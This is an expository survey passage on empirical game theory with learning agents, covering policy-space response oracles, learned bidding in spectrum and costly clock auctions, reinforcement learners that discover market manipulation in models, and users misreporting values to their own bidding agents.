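Once the learner has found a profitable deviation, the tester can let the other bidders respond to it, then let the first bidder respond to them, and so on. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum organised this into a loop in 2003 and called it double oracle, an oracle being any procedure that returns a best response. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues combined a more general version with deep reinforcement learning under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

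1. Give each player one or more starting strategies, simulate every combination, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Choose a target, which is a mixed strategy for each player over the strategies in the table.
3. For each player, train a new policy against the other players' part of the target. At the start of every training episode, draw the rivals' strategies afresh from the target.
4. Add the new policies to the table and simulate the combinations it lacks.
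5. Return to step 2. Stop when the new policies gain less than some small amount, or when the budget runs out.

In double oracle, the target is a Nash equilibrium of the table. With an exact oracle, the loop ends when every player's best response to that equilibrium is already in the table. No player can then gain by switching to any other strategy, so the equilibrium of the table is also an equilibrium of the full game. With a learning algorithm as the oracle, the loop ends when training fails to find an improvement.

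### Choosing the target

The rule for choosing the target in step 2, which researchers call a meta-strategy solver, determines which strategies the loop discovers. A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows how the main rules differ. Scissors wins 3 points for beating paper, any other win is worth 1 point, and the loser loses the same amount. Both players start with rock. The best response to rock is paper, so both add paper to the table.

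| Target rule | Target | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Latest strategy | Paper | 3 |
| Nash equilibrium of the table | Paper | 3 |
| Uniform | Rock and paper, half each | 1 |
| Minimum regret | 60% rock, 40% paper | 0.6 |

Responding to the latest strategy is a simple form of self-play. Here it leads from paper to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. The uniform rule weights all strategies added so far equally, which reproduces fictitious play, a 1951 method in which players respond to the average of each other's past play. Neither rule uses the payoffs in the table.

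When only rock and paper are available, the Nash rule has both players choose paper, because paper is better whatever the rival does. The minimum-regret rule picks the combination of strategies in the table that has the lowest regret in the full game. Adding strategies can never raise this minimum, because every earlier combination is still available. But computing it requires searching for the best deviation from one candidate combination after another, and each search may require training a new policy.

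Lanctot and colleagues argued that responses to a Nash target overfit, meaning that they work well against the current equilibrium and badly against other opponents. An equilibrium often gives zero probability to most of the strategies in the table, so a policy trained against it doesn't learn to respond to them. In the auction, a learner whose rivals all bid 30% gets no practice against a rival who bids 60%, and may do badly if the next equilibrium includes one. Schvartzman and Wellman had already seen the Nash rule approach an equilibrium very slowly, and found that adding random strategies sped it up substantially.

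Smith and colleagues show how a round can be wasted in rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 has one policy that mostly plays scissors and another that is an imperfect response to rock. Player 2 has rock and paper, and the table's equilibrium mixes them evenly. Player 1's best response to this mixture is paper, but adding paper to the table still doesn't let player 1 form the game's true equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time. Smith and colleagues therefore build a single opponent by averaging the Q-values of player 2's policies instead of mixing the policies. The averaged values favour scissors, which does reasonably well against both of player 1's policies. The best response to scissors is rock, and adding rock lets player 1 form the equilibrium.

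### More strategies, more regret

Paper was an exact best response to rock, yet adding it raised the regret of the table's equilibrium from 1 to 3. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman constructed a game in which the regret keeps rising until the very last step. Wellman and colleagues reproduce it in their survey. Two players have the same four strategies, and each player's payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 | Rival plays 3 | Rival plays 4 |
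|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Among the first three strategies, the highest-numbered one available is always best. If the analyst adds the strategies in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the equilibria are:

| Strategies in the table | Both players choose | Each earns | A switch to 4 earns | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
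| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An exact oracle would go straight from strategy 1 to strategy 4. A weak learner might produce the slow order by finding a slightly better strategy each time and missing the best one. A tester relying on this learner would measure a gain of 1 from each new strategy while the true regret climbed from 3 to 5. If the learner never found strategy 4, the loop would stop at strategy 3 with a measured regret of zero.

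### Comparing target rules fairly

Researchers usually compare target rules by plotting regret against the number of rounds. To do so they must pick one combination of strategies from each table and measure its regret in the full game. Many studies used the target rule itself to pick it. They measured a Nash run at its Nash equilibrium and a uniform run at its uniform mixture. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show how this goes wrong with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

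| Own strategy | Rival plays A | Rival plays B | Rival plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Starting from A, both rules add C. The equilibrium of the table is now C against C, where switching to B would gain 2. The uniform mixture of A and C has a regret of 1.5, so the uniform rule seems to be ahead, although both tables contain the same strategies. In the next round, the Nash rule adds B and reaches an equilibrium of the full game. The uniform rule adds a second copy of C, which lowers its regret to about 1.37 by changing the weights in the average.

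Wang and colleagues therefore require the same solver for every table, whichever rule built it. The ideal solver is minimum regret, since it measures the best that a set of strategies can offer and reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium. When it takes too much computation, they use the available solver that gives the lowest regret. This changes some conclusions about Leduc poker, a common benchmark game with two rounds and six cards. Lanctot and colleagues had proposed a new target rule that gives every strategy in the table at least a small probability. When each rule is measured by its own solver, the new rule appears far better than the Nash rule. In Wang, Ma and Wellman's 2021 preprint of the same paper, measuring both at their Nash equilibria left little difference between them. When the new rule's solver was used for both, which gave lower regrets, the new rule had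 an advantage late in the run, but a smaller one than the original comparison suggested.

### Stopping short of equilibrium

The minimum probability in Lanctot and colleagues' rule is a kind of regularisation, which means deliberately limiting how closely a method fits its current data. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, regularise the target by stopping the search for an equilibrium early. They run replicator dynamics on the table, starting from equal probabilities, until the regret within the table falls below a threshold. The resulting approximate equilibrium usually still gives some weight to strategies that an exact equilibrium would drop.

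In two-player Leduc poker, this method reached low regret much faster than the Nash and uniform rules, and also beat Lanctot and colleagues' rule by a wide margin. Every threshold Wang and Wellman tried gave a better final result than the Nash rule. Performance improved and then got worse as the threshold rose, so both too little and too much regularisation hurt performance. Their explanation is that the early-stopped target has higher regret than the Nash equilibrium within the table but lower regret in the full game, and they observed this throughout the run. In the rock and paper example, moving some weight from paper back to rock has the same effect.

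Wang and Wellman found that the target with the lowest regret in the full game is not the best one, so a target's quality depends on more than its regret. The lowest-regret combination may barely change from one round to the next, so the learner keeps training against nearly the same opponents and the new strategies lack variety. The survey also reports robust performance from targets that balance equilibrium and minimum regret, but it concludes that nobody yet knows which rule is best for a given game.

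Two of the other experiments are closer to mechanisms, because the players' interests conflict only in part. In a computer-security game, an attacker tries to take over a network of 100 nodes and a defender can protect any subset of them. The early-stopped rule converged faster than the Nash and uniform rules, and its results varied less between runs. But the full game was too large to analyse, so Wang and Wellman confined it to 125 strategies trained in advance, and the regrets don't cover strategies outside that set. In the second experiment, two players had up to ten rounds to divide three items. Solutions to the tables built with the early-stopped rule gave the players a higher total payoff than solutions to the tables built with four other rules, under each of five solution methods. These figures are averages over five runs.

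### The cost of filling the table

PSRO needs simulation both to train new policies and to fill in the payoff table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, find that filling the table takes far more time. When N players each receive their Mth strategy, the table gains Mᴺ − (M − 1)ᴺ new combinations, and each needs K simulations. For four players, ten strategies each and 1,000 simulations per combination, that comes to

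(10⁴ − 9⁴) × 1,000 = 3,439,000

simulations, whereas training one policy takes around 10,000 by their estimate. The example overstates the gap for many mechanisms. If the four players are interchangeable bidders, only 220 of the new combinations are distinct, which cuts the total to 220,000. Training can also take longer than 10,000 episodes, and in their own experiments it took at least twice that. Filling the table is still a heavy burden with several players, and it grows with every round.

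Part of the remedy is to reuse the training episodes. In each one, the learner plays a strategy drawn from the target, so the program can record how well that strategy did. Anytime PSRO, a 2022 method by Stephen McAleer and colleagues, updates the target from these records during training. The weight on strategy i becomes

wᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ)

where Sᵢ is the strategy's average score over the last 1,000 episodes in which it played, and η controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With η = 2 and two strategies that average 0.5 and 0, the weights are 73% and 27%. The target thus shifts towards whatever gives the learner the most trouble. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this brings it close to the minimum-regret target without any payoff table.

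Liu and colleagues also limit how many strategies each player keeps. After that, each new strategy replaces an old one. To choose which to drop, the program builds a rough payoff table from the training records and sets aside the strategies that the table's equilibrium uses. It repeats this with the remaining strategies until none are left, then drops the one with the least weight in the last group. Dropping the strategy with the lowest average score would be risky, because a strategy that loses to most others may be the only one that beats the strongest. In Leduc poker, dropping strategies at random gave clearly worse results than this method.

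Ordinary PSRO took 2.6 times as long as this method in Leduc poker. In Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, it took 1.8 times as long with two players and 6.2 times as long with three. The new method did slightly better than the best existing variant in Leduc poker and also did better in Goofspiel. A limit of 30 strategies suited these games, but Liu and colleagues expect harder games to need retuning.

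They also acknowledge that without an accurate payoff table it is hard to tell which strategy the method ends up with. A tester would have to simulate the proposed equilibrium and its deviations separately. It is unclear how well these results carry over to auctions. In card games one player's gain is another's loss, but bidders can all gain together, as the three bidders do when they all bid 30% instead of 70%.

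### When the learner is weak

PSRO may stop because no profitable deviation exists or because the learner could not find one. The stop alone doesn't show which is true, but there are ways to tell whether the learner is weak.

The training budget is the first thing to vary. If doubling the number of episodes still raises the trained payoff, the search was not finished. Smith and colleagues note that the analyst normally fixes the budget before the first round, although no single budget may suit every later target. They sampled 300 combinations of training settings for each game, then chose among them using opponents from earlier PSRO runs. A budget that was ample at the start can also become too small as the target gains opponents. With 20,000 episodes and a uniform target, the learner meets each opponent 4,000 times if there are five, but only 200 times if there are 100.

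Mixed targets also make the rewards noisier. The learner does not know which rival it has drawn, so the same bid after the same observation may win in one episode and lose in the next. Smith and colleagues avoid this noise by training against one policy at a time. One of their methods, for two-player games, trains a response only to the rival's newest policy and stores that response. It then builds a response to any mixture by averaging the stored responses' Q-values, using the mixture's weights. They report solutions at least as good as those of standard PSRO with substantially less training.

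The random seed determines the network's starting weights and which random bids the learner tries. If one of five seeds leads to a deviation that gains 2 and the others lead to none, the regret is at least 2, provided that the gain holds up in new episodes. The average gain of 0.4 would understate the regret, which is the gain from the best deviation. The difference between seeds also suggests that five may be too few. Minor software details can matter too. Most public PSRO programs carry over the training algorithm's internal state from one round to the next, and Liu and colleagues found that resetting it generally improved the results.

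Some deviations are almost impossible to find by random trial. A deviation might require three particular bids in a row, where the first two lose money and only the third makes up for it. A learner that bids at random 5% of the time, choosing among ten possible bids, will make a given unusual bid with probability 0.005, and all three about once in eight million episodes. More seeds would hardly help. The tester would do better to start the learner from a policy that already makes the first two bids, or to reward it for making them.

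Measuring regret only against strategies that the training runs have already produced can also hide a weak search. Wang and colleagues compared this measure with exact regret in games small enough to compute both. Some strategy combinations with high true regret had very little measured regret. In one comparison, the method with the higher true regret had the lower measured regret. Smith and colleagues add policies from separate runs so that every method is tested against the same set, but the result is still only a lower bound on true regret.

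A tester can also try the learner on a problem with a known answer, such as the two-bidder first-price auction with a truthful rival, where the best bid is half the bidder's value. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because this is about the easiest auction there is, and a sequence of sales is much harder to learn than a single bid.

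## What have learning agents found that equilibrium proofs had not shown?

Learning agents have produced results in three kinds of gap left by equilibrium proofs, though some of those results could have been derived by hand. First, a format may be too complicated for anyone to solve. Second, a proof may describe one equilibrium of a game that has several, without explaining why participants would end up there. Third, a proof may assume behaviour that participants need not follow, such as every rival playing the equilibrium too. Wellman and colleagues warn that the gaps may be systematic, because theorists who simplify models to solve them may keep leaving out the same features.

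### A spectrum auction that nobody has solved

Governments often sell radio spectrum by clock auction. The auctioneer posts a price for each product (a group of equivalent licences), and each bidder says how many licences of each product it wants. If bidders want more licences of a product than are available, the auctioneer raises its price and runs another round. Once no product has excess demand, each bidder pays the final prices for the licences it last requested.

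The rules for spectrum auctions can fill more than fifty pages, and regulators change them from one sale to the next. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) point out that theory offers little help. Riedel and Wolfstetter proved in 2006 that, in equilibrium, bidders in one format can end the auction in the first round, but the proof requires a single product, infinitesimal price increases and bidders who know each other's values. d'Eon and colleagues instead trained bidders by reinforcement learning and used them to compare two versions of one rule.

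The auctioneer refuses any reduction in a bidder's demand that would leave a product with less demand than supply, so when two bidders ask to reduce at once, the auctioneer may be able to grant only part of what they want. Canada's 3500 MHz auction used the drop-by-bidder rule, under which the auctioneer put the bidders in random order and processed each one's whole request before moving to the next. The alternative, drop-by-licence, splits the requests into single licences and processes those in random order. A separate activity rule gives each licence a number of points and forbids a bidder's total from rising between rounds, so nobody can bid for little early on and for everything at the end.

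The model has two bidders, one full licence and four small licences, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Each bidder has been asking for three small licences, which has pushed the price of each to $7.72 million. At that price, a full licence's worth of bandwidth costs about $12.9 million, while the full licence itself still costs $12 million. Each bidder is therefore tempted to drop two small licences and bid for the full one. Together they are asking for six small licences and only four are available, so the auctioneer can accept only two drops in total.

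Suppose a small licence carries 6 points and the full one 10. Under drop-by-bidder, one bidder drops two small licences and gets the full one, and the other keeps its three small ones. Under drop-by-licence, the auctioneer accepts two of four single drops. If every order is equally likely, the two come from different bidders two times in three. In that case each bidder frees only 6 points, which is too few for the full licence, and ends up with two small ones.

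This arithmetic shows why bidders should fear a simultaneous switch under drop-by-licence. Predicting what they will do instead is much harder, because it depends on their values, their beliefs about each other, and how prices move in later rounds.

### Making the auction small enough to check

A model of the full rule book would contain too many situations to solve. d'Eon and colleagues recommend starting with two or three products and choosing price steps that end the auction within ten rounds. Some simplifications changed the behaviour they wanted to study. When they put a hard limit on the number of rounds and penalised every bidder for reaching it, weak bidders could threaten to keep bidding until the limit, which forced stronger bidders to give up a licence. When bidders knew each other's values exactly, the auctions often ended in one round. The final model therefore gives each bidder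 up to seven equally likely types, drawn from a value model based on the 2014 Canadian auction.

D'Eon and colleagues made two adjustments to training. A bidder who is sure to lose can bid anything without affecting its own payoff, but its bids still change what the winner pays and how long the auction lasts. They therefore added a small penalty for bids that were less profitable at current prices, which settled such ties in favour of simple bids. They also made opponents bid at random 1% of the time, to discourage equilibria that depend on perfect coordination. Across 100 runs per version, the penalty led to exact equilibria more often, while the random bids made no difference by the end of training.

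D'Eon and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which records how much better each bid would have done in every situation. The other was proximal policy optimisation, a deep-learning method that needed a lot of tuning. After training, they made each bidder always choose its most probable bid. With no randomness left in the bidding, a program could search every possible deviation and compute each bidder's regret exactly, whereas the searches described so far give only a lower bound. Of 1,000 runs, 904 reached an exact Nash equilibrium of the model. They discarded the 24 runs in which the bidders' regrets added up to more than 0.1.

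When bidders had three or more types, drop-by-licence could produce longer auctions than drop-by-bidder, with higher revenue and lower welfare (the total value of the licences to their winners). Under drop-by-bidder, both bidders would try to switch at once, a random draw decided who succeeded, and the auction ended. Under drop-by-licence, bidders avoided switching at the same time, and no equilibrium in any of the games involved a random draw. In many games this prolonged the auction, and prices kept rising.

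A designer who skipped the learning step would have reached the opposite conclusion. d'Eon and colleagues also simulated straightforward bidders, who ask for whatever is most profitable at current prices without thinking ahead. These bidders switched simultaneously, so drop-by-licence often left a licence unsold and drop-by-bidder earned more. But straightforward bidding isn't an equilibrium. In the seven-type games, the two bidders' regrets from it totalled between 0.18 and 3.10.

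The main result is about what could happen, because different runs of the same game reached different equilibria. d'Eon and colleagues report the whole range and do not treat the most frequent equilibrium as the most plausible, since the frequency depends on the algorithm. They say they would have drawn very different conclusions from one equilibrium per game.

The result also did not hold in larger auctions. With three bidders, a fifth small licence and price steps of 20% instead of 5%, drop-by-bidder gave longer auctions, higher revenue and higher welfare. This may be because three bidders can all safely try to switch under that rule, which leaves competition for the next round. The number of bidders, the supply and the price steps all changed together, so it is hard to say which caused the reversal. The evidence is also weaker, because the exact regret check finished within an hour for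 only 46 of the 100 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation. In those 46, the bidders' total regret never exceeded 0.03, but the reported outcomes include the other 54. Proximal policy optimisation mostly failed at this size.

So a regulator couldn't use this study to choose between the two rules. It does show that the choice can change bidding, and that a simulation with naive bidders can get the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who had seen the learned strategies could explain by hand why bidders avoid switching together, as in the arithmetic above. The effect on revenue would be much harder to derive, and the three-bidder games suggest there may be no general answer.

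### A theorem about one equilibrium

In some auctions, bidders pay a cost each time they stay in. A blockchain auction, for instance, may charge a network fee for each response. The seller can promise to refund the cost in some rounds so that bidders compete for longer. Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026), in *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, ask which rounds are worth refunding. They prove a theorem for a small case, then train bidders to test whether learned play matches it.

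The small case has two bidders and one object. Each bidder privately sees a signal, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The object is worth the sum of the two signals to both bidders. The price starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.5 to a maximum of 2. At each price below 2, the bidders decide simultaneously whether to stay. If only one stays, she wins at that price. If both stay, the price rises. If both leave, or if the price reaches 2, a coin toss decides who buys at that price.

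The theorem concerns equilibria in which a bidder with signal 0 leaves immediately and a bidder with signal 1 stays. If both stay at the opening, each knows that the object is worth 2, and the theorem assumes that they follow the same strategy from then on. If staying costs little enough, the seller earns most by refunding the last decision in full and nothing else. Nelson and colleagues compare this schedule only with others that offer both bidders the same refund in each round.

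With a cost of 0.1, we can work out the bidding backwards:

- At 1.5, the seller refunds the cost, so both bidders stay. The price reaches 2 and neither makes a profit.
- At 1, a bidder who stays pays 0.1 and wins a surplus of 1 if the rival leaves. If the rival stays too, she gets nothing further. A bidder who leaves gets half the surplus on average if the rival also leaves. If the rival stays with probability 0.8, both choices are worth 0.1, so each bidder stays with probability 0.8.
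- At 0.5, staying costs 0.1 and leads to a round worth 0.1. The bidders break even, and both stay.

The final refund thus keeps both bidders in at 0.5, where they pay their own costs. The table compares it with three other schedules:

| What the seller refunds | Chance of staying at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | Average net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87, 1, 0.6 | 0.1248 |
| Everything except the opening | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1260 |
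| Everything | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0660 |
| Only the last decision | 1, 0.8, 1 | 0.1361 |

Revenue is low throughout because the object sells for 0 unless both signals are 1, which happens in 9% of auctions. In those auctions, moving from the second schedule to the last lowers the average sale price from 2 to 1.64 but cuts refunds from 0.60 to about 0.13.

The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria. For example, once both bidders know that the object is worth 2, the remaining rounds also have an equilibrium in which one bidder stays to the end and the other leaves at once. The object then sells for only 0.5. A seller who relied on the theorem would want to know whether bidders are likely to play the equilibrium it describes.

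Nelson and colleagues set up their experiment so that the learners could contradict the theory. For auctions with two, three and four bidders, they computed the predicted strategies under each schedule and confirmed that no bidder could gain by deviating from them. They then trained bidders for two million iterations from random starting points, without giving them the predictions. Afterwards they measured how much a bidder could gain by deviating from the learned play and, separately, how close that play was to the prediction, because the learners might reach an equilibrium that nobody had predicted.

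The learned strategies mostly matched the theory. In 141 of 150 learned strategy profiles, the probabilities of staying were within five percentage points of the prediction in every situation the predicted play could reach. No bidder in any profile could gain more than 0.00025 by deviating. With two bidders, refunding only the last decision earned the most of the four schedules at every cost and from every starting point.

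All nine mismatches came from four-bidder auctions without refunds, where probabilities differed from the prediction by up to 0.12. Bidders in that equilibrium are mostly indifferent between staying and leaving, and some situations rarely arise, so the learner gets little feedback to correct an error. Revenue was still within 0.0011 of the prediction.

But 141 out of 150 overstates the support for the theorem, because all bidders in a run shared one strategy while they learned and so could never have settled on an equilibrium in which one bidder outlasts the other. The experiment shows that identical learners find the predicted equilibrium. It is still unknown whether bidders who learn separately would find it too.

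### Refund schedules beyond the theorem

Nelson and colleagues also searched for good schedules in a game that the theorem doesn't cover. The game has four bidders, four decisions at prices 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a cost of about 0.307 for each stay. The seller can refund none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the cost at each decision, which gives 625 schedules. The researchers trained bidders ten times on each schedule.

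The best schedule refunded half the cost at price 1, a quarter at price 2 and nothing at the other prices. It earned 0.4898 on average, about 4% more than the 0.4718 from no refunds. Refunding only the last decision, which was the best policy in the small case, earned 0.4720, almost the same as no refunds. Refunding everything earned 0.0879. The runner-up, which also refunded a quarter of the cost at price 3, effectively tied with the best schedule. All of the top ten schedules refunded nothing at the opening and half the cost at price 1.

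The best of the 625 candidate schedules beat no refunds by 0.0180, with a standard error of 0.0001 across training runs, so luck in training doesn't explain its lead. But the standard error doesn't measure how the schedule would do in other auctions. The game differs from the theorem's in the number of bidders, the cost and the price steps, so we can't tell from the search which of these made earlier refunds worthwhile.

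Part of the pattern is easy to explain afterwards. If bidding stays the same, the seller loses about 0.09 for each extra quarter of the cost refunded at the opening, and longer competition would have to make up that loss. Nelson and colleagues don't derive the best schedule by hand, so for now it is a finding from learned play without a proof.

### Rivals who don't play the equilibrium

When rivals don't play their equilibrium strategies, an agent may earn more by departing from its own, but the equilibrium proof doesn't show how much more. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thoma, Curry and colleagues, 2023) measured this gain in multi-round auctions.

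They use the set-up described earlier, in which a single learner faces rivals whose strategies never change. The learner uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that estimates the value of each bid much as Q-learning does but trains a separate network to choose the bids and adds a bonus for keeping them varied.

The learner has to find a good strategy for every value it might have. Thoma and colleagues speed this up with experience relabelling. Suppose the learner has a value of 0.5 and wins at 0.4, for a profit of 0.1. With a value of 0.9, the same bids would have produced the same outcome but a profit of 0.5. The program can therefore reuse the episode to train the learner's strategy for a value of 0.9, where a bid of 0.4 may be much better.

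They tested the learner only in auctions where they already knew the best response:

| Auction | Rivals' strategy | Best possible average profit | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good, second price, two bidders | Equilibrium | 0.1667 | 0.1654 |
| One good, first price, two bidders | Equilibrium | 0.1667 | 0.1657 |
| Two goods in turn, first price, three bidders | Equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.262 |
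| Purchase of two units, three sellers | Equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.0498 |
| Two goods in turn, first price, three bidders | Truthful | 0.1458 | 0.1442 |
| Purchase of two units, two sellers | Truthful | 0.9 | 0.8813 |

The four auctions with equilibrium rivals serve as controls, and the learner comes close to the best response in all of them. In the third row, its profit appears to exceed the maximum possible. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, but they averaged over 4,000 draws of the bidders' values, which should give a standard error of only about 0.004. They list the difference as 0.002, so the 0.262 may be a misprint.

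In the last two rows, the learner profits from what truthful rivals reveal. When the auctioneer sells two goods in turn, each bidder wants only one and leaves after winning. Both rivals bid their values, so if the learner deliberately loses the first sale, the rival with the higher value wins and pays that value. The learner then knows that the remaining rival's value is below the first price. Its best bid in the second sale is half its own value or the first price, whichever is lower, because bidding the first price is enough to win. Averaged over all values, this strategy earns 7/48, or 0.1458. Truthful bidding earns nothing when winners pay their own bids, so this is also the average regret of bidding truthfully.

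In the purchase of two units, the bidders are sellers and the lowest offer wins. Each seller has a cost type θ between 1 and 2. Her first unit costs 0.2θ and her second costs 0.8θ. A truthful rival offers the first unit at 0.2θ, which reveals θ, and then has to ask four times as much for the second. The best response is to lose the first round and then ask exactly four times the price that won it, since the buyer splits the purchase when offers tie. A seller who does this receives 1.2 on average for a unit that costs her 0.3. The learner found this strategy but asked slightly less than the rival's price, so it earned 2% less than it could have.

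Thoma and colleagues derived both best responses by hand before training, so the learner discovered nothing new about these auctions. The results show that the method can find a deviation that involves losing on purpose to gain information, which a tester who varies one bid at a time would miss. They propose trying the method next on dynamic auctions for bundles of goods, where nobody has a formula to check it against.

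### Manipulating a market price

A proof that a market can be manipulated usually assumes a trader who knows exactly how prices react to trades, but real traders have to learn this from noisy data. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied whether a learning algorithm could find a profitable manipulation without that knowledge.

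In their model, a trader has 21 steps to buy and sell a single asset and must end with none of it. Any average profit must therefore come from the trader's own effect on the price. A trade of size v moves the market price permanently by 0.0001 × |v|^0.1, upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Because the exponent is small, a trade twice as large moves the price only 7% more, so many small purchases raise the price more than a few large sales lower it. Each trade also has a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size. If the permanent effect were proportional to size, with the same coefficients, every such round trip would lose money on average.

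Tsaknaki and colleagues first solve a simple version by hand, in which the trader buys α per step for a while and then sells at another constant rate. The expected profit has the form

Aα^1.1 − Bα²

where A and B depend on how many steps go to buying. When α is small, α² is much smaller than α^1.1, so the trader makes money on average whenever A is positive. With the coefficients in the study, the formula gives the highest profit when the trader buys for 18 steps and sells everything in the last three, at six times the pace. This is a pump-and-dump scheme. With more than two trading rates there is no formula, so they ran a numerical optimiser from 500 random starting points.

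They then compared two ways of learning from the same amount of data. One method was given the correct form of the model, estimated its coefficients from simulated trades and optimised against the estimates. The other was a reinforcement learning algorithm given no information about the model. When volatility (the size of random price movements) was low, the estimates were very accurate and the model-based method did better. At intermediate volatility the reinforcement learner did better, finding profitable manipulations even with little data. At high volatility neither method could find profitable manipulations.

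Volatility doesn't appear in the formula for expected profit, so the proof gives the same opportunity for profit in a calm market as in a volatile one. But volatility determines whether a trader who has to learn can use that opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the pump-and-dump scheme by hand, without a learning algorithm. The experiments added the conditions under which an algorithm whose only objective is profit will discover manipulation on its own.

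Álvaro Cartea's talk *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (2023) takes a theoretical approach to the same problem. It concerns spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. Cartea used a simple model of an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, to find conditions under which a learning algorithm will come to spoof. Data from the Nasdaq exchange suggest that the market is conducive to this. The result is a prediction about what algorithms would learn there, and it doesn't show that any have learned to spoof.

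Some manipulation cannot be detected by analysing the market alone because the profit comes from elsewhere. A financial benchmark is a published figure, calculated from market prices, that determines the payments on other contracts. A trader who holds such contracts may accept losses in the market to move the benchmark. Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated this with simple hand-written trading strategies. The manipulator earned less in the market but more than made up for it with gains from the benchmark. The traders as a group also earned less in the market. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. The hand-written strategies had already revealed the problem because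 the simulation included the manipulator's contracts in her payoff. A learner rewarded only for market profits would have had no reason to manipulate the benchmark.

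## Do users gain by misreporting to the learning agents that act for them?

An advertiser who uses bidding software types in what a click is worth to her, and the software then bids for her in thousands of auctions. The number she types is a report to the software, not to the auction. She can sometimes earn more by misreporting her value, even though the software is designed to earn as much as possible for her, and even if the auction is strategyproof.

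In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan model each user as having a true type and entering a declaration, which may differ from it, into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game with each other for many rounds, each trying to maximise a payoff calculated from its user's declaration. A user's own payoff is the average over all rounds, calculated from her true type. Kolumbus and Nisan call the resulting game between users, in which each user's strategy is her declaration, the meta-game. They call it manipulation-free if truthful declarations by all users form a Nash equilibrium.

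Each agent is a no-regret learner, so it does well against the bids it faces. But it also affects those bids, because the rivals' agents learn from what it does. Strategyproofness means that a bidder can't gain by misreporting while the rivals' bids stay the same, so it doesn't rule out gains from a declaration that changes the rivals' bids in later rounds.

In an example market, two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. In games of this kind, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the only Nash equilibrium for the declared costs. If the firms declare costs x₁ and x₂, the average output of the first firm's agent approaches (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3, and that of the second firm's agent approaches (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

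| Declared costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

Declaring 3/8 makes the first firm's agent produce too much. If the rival kept producing 1/6, this would cut the first firm's profit to 1/48. But the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, which raises the price enough to make the misreport profitable. The second firm has the same incentive to misreport. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms declare 2/5 and earn less than if both had told the truth.

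Misreporting by everyone does not always hurt the users. In games like matching pennies, either user can gain by misreporting alone, but in the equilibrium of the meta-game both earn what they would have earned by being truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which both users end up better off. One user has a dominant strategy and earns 2 if everyone is truthful. By overstating one of her payoffs, she gets her agent to play her other strategy half the time, and she earns 3 once the rival's agent adapts. They prove that a user with a dominant strategy in the single round gains by misreporting whenever she would do better by committing to a strategy first and letting the rival respond, provided that the software accepts a wide enough range of declarations.

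### A losing agent that stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, apply the idea to two agents in a repeated second-price auction for one item. The users' values stay fixed, and the agents choose bids from a grid, never bidding above the declared value. Each agent uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that keeps a weight for every possible bid and chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, the algorithm computes the payoff u that each bid would have earned and multiplies that bid's weight by 1 + ηu, where η is a small learning rate.

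Suppose one user declares a value of 1 and the other declares 0.5. If the agents bid these values, the price would be 0.5. In the simulations it averaged 0.27. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price stays below 0.5 in the long run:

1. For the low agent, a bid of 0.5 is never worse than any other bid, so its probability never falls.
2. The high agent therefore keeps missing out on profitable wins when it bids 0.5 or less, while any higher bid always wins. It soon all but stops making low bids.
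3. From then on, the low agent loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing, and the low bids that it has not yet unlearned keep their probabilities.
4. For the high agent, every bid above 0.5 wins at the same price. It spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1.

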